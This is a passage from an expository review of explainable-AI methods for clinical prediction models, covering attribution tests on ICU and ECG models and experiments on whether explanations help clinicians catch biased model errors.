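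Another, less excusable failure is that methods that remove or shuffle values let later readings influence the explanation, even though the researchers had built the model to use only current and earlier readings for each prediction. A prediction made at noon can't depend on a blood pressure taken at two o'clock, so the correct attribution for that reading is zero. Any credit it gets must come from the explanation method or from how the software ran it.

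Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask, which marks the values to keep or disturb. Two of these, DynaMask and ExtremalMask, produced smoother maps whose scores rose as failure approached. However, DynaMask penalises abrupt changes while it learns, so its smooth maps are weak evidence that it found what the model used. The researchers also judged all the maps by eye, and two patients are too few to show how often any of these problems occurs.

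A larger comparison is less favourable to DynaMask. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested it on five kinds of network trained on intensive-care records. DynaMask scored lower than Integrated Gradients on all five in their main deletion test, and its attributions matched a standard measure of organ failure no better than chance. They did not test ExtremalMask.

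A puzzling attribution map is easy to justify after the fact. *GARLIC* (2026), which describes an intensive-care model with built-in attributions, shows a patient without sepsis whose map emphasises several vital signs around hour 21. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear why the model highlighted those readings over similar stable ones. It still calls the attributions reasonable because stable readings are evidence against deterioration, but that argument would have supported highlighting almost any other hour.

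### Comparing methods with random scores

Fan and colleagues ran a more systematic test on MIMIC-IV, a public archive of hospital records from Boston. They trained three kinds of model to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), for a total of nine settings. They explained about 1,000 cases with each method and scored the results by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Gradient-weighted attention works only on models with attention, so it could be used in only six of the settings.

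| Method | Beat random scores | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME makes altered copies of a patient's record and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for them. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, and GIM adjusts gradients for the way attention works in language models. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random scores in three of nine settings, which is a poor result for methods whose output hospitals might show to doctors. But LIME used only 200 altered copies per patient and might have done better with more.

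Fan and colleagues estimate that SHAP would need about 300 hours to explain all 137,778 cases in the mortality set, and LIME 64 hours. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. They conclude that SHAP and LIME are impractical for this work. That is fair for a developer auditing a whole hospital's predictions, but SHAP's 300 hours is about eight seconds per case, which a doctor with one patient could tolerate.

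The result only partly applies to bedside monitors, because the models used laboratory results and diagnosis codes. Laboratory results usually arrive a few times a day, while a monitor produces long runs of nearly identical readings. Removing one heart-rate reading from such a run may hardly change the prediction, just as removing one measurement left the alarm on. A method that ranks laboratory results well could therefore rank vital signs poorly.

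### From single readings to clinical patterns

Doctors tend to think in patterns such as "the kidneys are failing", and when they are given a list of important readings, they have to find the pattern themselves. Yeo and colleagues tried to extract such patterns from the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal numbers from a small selection of reusable parts.

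Their version learns a dictionary of 1,280 parts. Each part has weights for the measurements involved and up to four time windows showing when it is active. A language model names each part based on examples from patients. One part, named "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria", combines rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output. The odds of death were about five times as high among patients in whom it was active.

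Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of these names from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, though they often disagreed about particular names (kappa between pairs of raters was 0.11 to 0.47). A common objection was that a name such as "cardiogenic shock" was more specific than the measurements could support.

These ratings test plausibility, and they show that the names mostly fit the patterns. The researchers tested separately whether the patterns affected predictions. Removing the 26 patterns ranked most important for a patient shifted the predicted probability of death by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.10 for 26 of the selected patterns chosen at random. The ranking therefore contains information about the model.

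Some of the patterns are still odd. One for severe acid build-up includes a type of insulin, possibly because many of the patients had diabetes. Another, for stable circulation, gives weight to a blood marker of heart failure that nobody had measured in any of the example patients. The network may have inferred something about the marker from other measurements, but a doctor can't check that against the record.

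The clinicians also compared two written explanations of the model's prediction for each of 50 patients. A language model wrote one from the patterns and the other from the readings that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. By majority vote, the clinicians judged that the pattern-based text identified clinical concepts better for 39 patients and worse for four. They also judged whether each text matched the analysis behind it. The two methods tied for 42 patients, and each did better for four.

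Much of the advantage came from the names. When another language model judged the same kind of comparison, pattern-based explanations won 33 to 15 with the names but only 24 to 23 without them. When a language model first summarised the Integrated Gradients readings as clinical concepts, that version won 39 to 11. Readers seem to have preferred clinical wording, regardless of its source.

Fluent wording may hide a weak link between an explanation and the prediction. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) found that a language model usually got the direction of risk right but matched the SHAP attributions only modestly. A multi-step version cited guidelines and the patient's own values more often but matched SHAP less well and got the direction right less consistently. The paper recommends showing missing values openly, since a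 language model can otherwise sound more certain than the evidence allows.

### What should replace a removed reading?

Yeo and colleagues' patterns scored highest of all the methods on four of the five networks in the main deletion test. But as with images, the result depends on what replaces the removed data, and the researchers tried three options. Averaged over their prediction tasks, the comparison with Integrated Gradients came out differently each time:

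| What replaced a removed reading | Networks on which the patterns beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the software deleted the reading) | 3 of 5 |
| The typical value for that measurement | 1 of 5 |
| The patient's own nearest reading | 4 of 5 |

DynaMask, which did badly in the main test, had by far the best score on one network when the software simply deleted the readings.

Suppose a patient's heart rate has been 130 all night. Deleting the 3 a.m. reading leaves a gap. Replacing it with a typical 86 creates a sudden dip that the model may never have seen in training. Replacing it with the nearest reading, from 2 a.m., leaves it at 130. Yeo and colleagues chose this last method as their main test because it is the most realistic. But because the value doesn't change, the method could make a long-lasting abnormality look unimportant, and doctors often worry most about lasting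 abnormalities.

### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a repeating wave with one tall spike per beat. Medical guidelines specify which part of the wave to examine for many conditions, so researchers can compare a model's attributions with the guidelines. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues made this comparison in *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) to test 13 gradient-based attribution methods on classifiers for four heart conditions.

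To detect ischaemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, doctors look at the ST segment of an ECG, a low stretch just after the spike. Random attribution scores put 38.1% of their weight on this segment. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time, put only 4.6% there. Applied to the same classifier, a variant that uses the signal's sign but ignores its height put 63.8% there.

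The difference arises because many methods multiply the model's sensitivity by the height of the signal. In an invented example, the spike is 1.5 millivolts high and the model's sensitivity to it is 0.4, while the ST segment is 0.1 millivolts high and the sensitivity is 2. The products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the spike gets three times as much credit even though the model is five times as sensitive to the ST segment. Multiplying by only the signal's sign gives 0.4 and 2.

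This bias is hidden when the spike is the correct region to highlight. Integrated Gradients put 96.2% of its weight in the guideline region for right bundle branch block, a conduction fault that changes the shape of the spike. For ischaemia, it put 29.0% in the guideline region, less than random scores did. Nine of the 13 methods fell below random on at least one condition, so a developer who tested only one condition could easily approve a method that fails on another.

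Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. They argue that one model can't account for both 4.6% and 63.8%, so the gap must come from the methods. They are right, but this doesn't show which figure is more faithful. As with the alarm, the two methods may be measuring different things.

The choice of baseline matters here too, because no living patient has an ECG that is zero throughout. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use a resting ECG as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and shift it in time until its beats line up with those in the new recording. Without this step, the method might compare a spike with a flat stretch and treat a difference in timing as important. They tested the method on recognising physical exertion, so its value for diagnosing disease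 is still unknown.

Grad-CAM has produced mixed results on ECG images. *X-Beat* (2026) compared the maps from a trained classifier with those from a network with random weights and found almost no correlation (−0.038), so the maps depended on training. But when Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) altered the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted in a different model, in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, the predicted risk hardly changed. Grad-CAM's grid is probably too coarse for the thin line of an ECG trace.

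Hutchinson and colleagues trained a model to detect heartbeats whose slow electrical recovery could lead to a dangerous rhythm. They trained one version on plain tracings and another on tracings with the recovery period coloured according to a clinical risk chart. Colouring made the attribution maps steadier and better placed with nearly every method. It also raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90, but this gain is less impressive because the labels came from the same chart.

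With the coloured version, the maps seemed much less faithful for heartbeats the model had missed. For one method, the median faithfulness score was 0.70 for at-risk beats the model flagged and −0.09 for those it missed, though these figures come from only 17 at-risk people. The score measures how far the predicted risk falls when the software disturbs the highlighted region, and the predicted risk for a missed beat is already low, so it has little room to fall. The maps for missed beats may be misleading, or the test may be unable to judge them. In a hospital, a missed beat would also raise no alert, so a doctor might never look at its map.

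## Do explanations help clinicians notice when a model is wrong?

An explanation protects a patient from a wrong prediction only if the clinician recognises that the model's reason is bad and therefore rejects the prediction. A heat map may accurately show that the model relied on a hospital's marker, but this doesn't help if the radiologist accepts the finding anyway. Regulators have asked for explanations partly because they hoped these would limit the harm from model errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations do this, using models they had deliberately made wrong.

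### Biased models with visible faults

The experiment was an online survey that ran from April 2022 to January 2023. The analysis included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each clinician saw nine written cases (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a long-term lung disease) were each a cause.

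The first two vignettes had no AI input, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. In the other six, a model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Three of these used a standard model and three used a biased one, but the clinicians weren't told which. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores. The other 226 also saw a Grad-CAM heat map whenever a score was above 50.

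Each clinician encountered one of three biases described in the trial's registration, which is copied on the website Syfrah. One model always gave pneumonia a high score if the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third did so for COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

The table combines the changes that Jabbour and colleagues report with the accuracy figures in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

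| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Most of the loss in accuracy with the biased models came from clinicians accepting diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

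With the biased models, clinicians who had heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have helped somewhat, since the upper end of that interval is nearly two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost. But clinicians who had them still did much worse than with no AI.

### Why the clinicians missed the fault

The researchers meant the faults to be easy to see. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an example in which the pneumonia model highlighted bones outside the lungs, because it was using features such as bone density to estimate the patient's age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

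Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, and fewer than a third had used clinical decision support software. They treated such patients but were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better.

The maps were probably hard to interpret. A highlighted vertebra shows which part of the image influenced the model's score, but the clinician still has to work out that bones reveal age and that the score is based on age. Someone who has seen only a few heat maps could easily mistake a highlight on the bones for ordinary imprecision in the map.

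Three vignettes also gave clinicians little chance to spot the pattern. They might have noticed it after seeing the model diagnose pneumonia in 30 patients over 80. The experiment can't show how much each of these reasons contributed, because it didn't vary the clinicians' training, the style of the maps or the number of cases.

A vignette also leaves out the ways a hospital can correct a mistake. A doctor who wrongly suspects pneumonia can order another test, ask a radiologist or see that antibiotics aren't working. But doctors in hospitals are often rushed, and in an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera of Yale and co-authors expect time pressure to worsen errors from automation bias. The loss in practice could therefore be smaller or larger than 11 points.

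### Keeping the prediction and changing the explanation

Later experiments have tested other kinds of explanation, usually by showing the same clinicians a model's predictions first without explanations and then with them. A rise in accuracy does not by itself show that an explanation helps clinicians catch errors. An explanation that only makes a good model more persuasive will also raise accuracy, because clinicians will accept more of the model's correct answers, even if they also accept more of its wrong ones.

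In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin images as melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI's explanations named the visible signs behind each of its diagnoses and marked where they were. The dermatologists' average accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

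Because there were only two possible diagnoses, the published figures allow an estimate of where the gain in accuracy came from. A dermatologist is right either by agreeing with a correct prediction or by disagreeing with a wrong one. Agreement with the classifier rose by 1.9 points in the eye-tracking analysis, from 644 to 658 of 753 readings, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Both increases would fit if dermatologists accepted correct predictions more often (by 2.3 points) and rejected wrong ones slightly more often (by 0.5 points). The estimate is rough because the accuracy figures cover more readings than the agreement figures. Still, it suggests that the explanations mostly helped dermatologists accept correct predictions and did little to help them reject wrong ones.

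Even the overall gain is uncertain. Everyone saw the images with explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

Adding heat maps to an AI's predictions did little to improve neurosurgeons' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The difference between the last two results was not statistically significant.

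*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) directly measured whether clinicians relied on a model at the right times. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the same estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched regions of the image to similar regions in the model's training images.

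Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when clinicians moved towards a model estimate that was more accurate than their own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was less accurate. By this measure, clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average error was 23.5 days when working alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

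With explanations, six of the ten clinicians had smaller errors, by up to 7.1 days, and four had larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. One of those four said the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm and stop revealing its predictions. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring the fetus, not by eye, so they may respond differently to explanations for a more familiar task.

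Written explanations may be riskier than heat maps. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 healthcare practitioners chest X-rays with heat maps, written explanations or both, and varied whether the AI's advice and explanations were correct. Written explanations led practitioners to rely on the AI too much, and adding heat maps reduced this over-reliance. Explanations were more useful when they were correct when the advice was correct and wrong when it was wrong. This is difficult to achieve in practice, because the model must give visibly poor reasons when its advice is wrong.

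The results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Strong and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment, in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But they also found studies in which clinicians relied too much on the AI, particularly when an explanation seemed very reassuring.

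Surveys of trust can't show whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024) found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven imaging studies, but greater trust is harmful if the model is wrong. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists described three kinds of explanation for a model that estimates how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted the kind that resembled clinical reasoning. A simpler kind let them check individual lesions for errors, but not how the model used those lesions to determine the cancer's stage.

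### Alerts and advice in intensive care

There is less evidence on vital-sign alerts, and much of it comes from interviews. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in Australian intensive care and showed them a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The tool had correctly alerted for two patients, and two attribution methods each listed the three main factors behind each alert.

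For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the other method's three factors matched it. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians were not very concerned by these conflicts as long as the alert was accurate.

That attitude makes sense for someone who already knows the alert is accurate, but a nurse at the bedside doesn't know this yet. Because every alert in the scenarios was correct, the interviews can't show whether an odd explanation would help a nurse dismiss a false one. The interviews do suggest that clinicians may pay little attention to a strange explanation once they trust the tool.

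*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) tested physicians in a physical simulation of intensive care, where an AI gave them treatment recommendations, some of them unsafe. The physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they did not stop every unsafe one. They also looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no more at the explanations. This suggests that they recognised bad advice mainly from its content, for example because a dose looked wrong for the patient. Alerts based on a risk score give clinicians much less content to judge, so the result may not apply to them.

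Many developers of vital-sign models publish explanations without testing them on clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for patients with sepsis, found explanations in 64 studies, few of which showed how the explanations would change what a clinician does.

### Are explanations worth showing at the bedside?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to improve decisions about individual patients. When a method highlights a lung, the clinician can't tell whether the model detected pneumonia there or something else in the same place, and has to fall back on intuition. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, both at the hospital that developed the model and at others.

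Jabbour and colleagues' results support this. In their experiment, many clinicians also accepted the model's diagnosis even though the maps looked wrong, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues worry about maps that look sensible when the model is wrong.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, largely accept the objection for images but not for health records. Unlike a single pixel, a glucose level means something by itself, so a doctor who sees that a model relied on glucose and body mass index can consider whether that makes sense.

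Readable inputs make an absurd reason easier to spot, but they don't help much when a model gives too much weight to a reasonable one. Suppose the biased pneumonia model had worked from records and listed "age 84" as its main reason. The clinician would no longer have to infer age from highlighted bones, but might well accept the reason, because older people do get pneumonia more often. One patient's explanation wouldn't show that the model gives a high score to everyone over 80.

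Cinà and colleagues also argue that misuse is a reason to train people, not to abandon the tool. They say that researchers often misunderstand *p*-values, yet nobody concludes that science should give up significance testing. This is a fair reply, but none of the experiments above compared clinicians trained to read explanations with clinicians who weren't, so the benefit of training is still a guess.

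Proponents' best argument for showing explanations at the bedside is that clinicians already weigh conflicting evidence. If an explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless, and the clinician finds that result worrying, the clinician has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. This could work well for models that use patient records. To test it, a trial would need to plant such errors in alerts and count how many false alerts clinicians dismiss and how many true alerts they keep.

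The two sides disagree less about validation than their titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace validation, but they think validation can't prevent every loss of control either. They have also softened their claim about explainable AI. The preprint of their article, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022), called it "our main tool against loss of control", while the published version calls it "a useful tool".

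### Looking for faults across many patients

Both sides support developers and auditors using explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to monitor systems for flaws and biases. Cinà and colleagues want developers to use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of variables. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. A doctor at the bedside would learn nothing from this, because staff usually call a priest when they already expect the patient to die. But developers can learn from it that the model partly depends on what staff already believe, and that its predictions could go wrong if the pattern of visits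 changes.

Validation can find some faults without any explanation. Suppose an auditor tests the biased pneumonia model on 1,000 patients:

| Age | Patients without pneumonia | Wrongly flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 640 | 32 | 95% |
| 80 or over | 140 | 140 | 0% |
| All | 780 | 172 | 78% |

The overall figure looks mediocre, but an auditor who divided the patients by age would see the fault immediately. Dividing them by body mass index would reveal the body-mass-index bias.

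The image filter is harder to detect, because few auditors would think to group patients by how software had processed their X-rays. Seeing the same strange highlights on dozens of films could help them work out what to check, as heat maps did in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study.

Cinà and colleagues suggest that clinicians could contribute to this work by reporting odd explanations. But many clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment overlooked highlights that the researchers thought were obvious. A hospital would therefore still need someone to check a regular sample of cases, including those nobody had reported.
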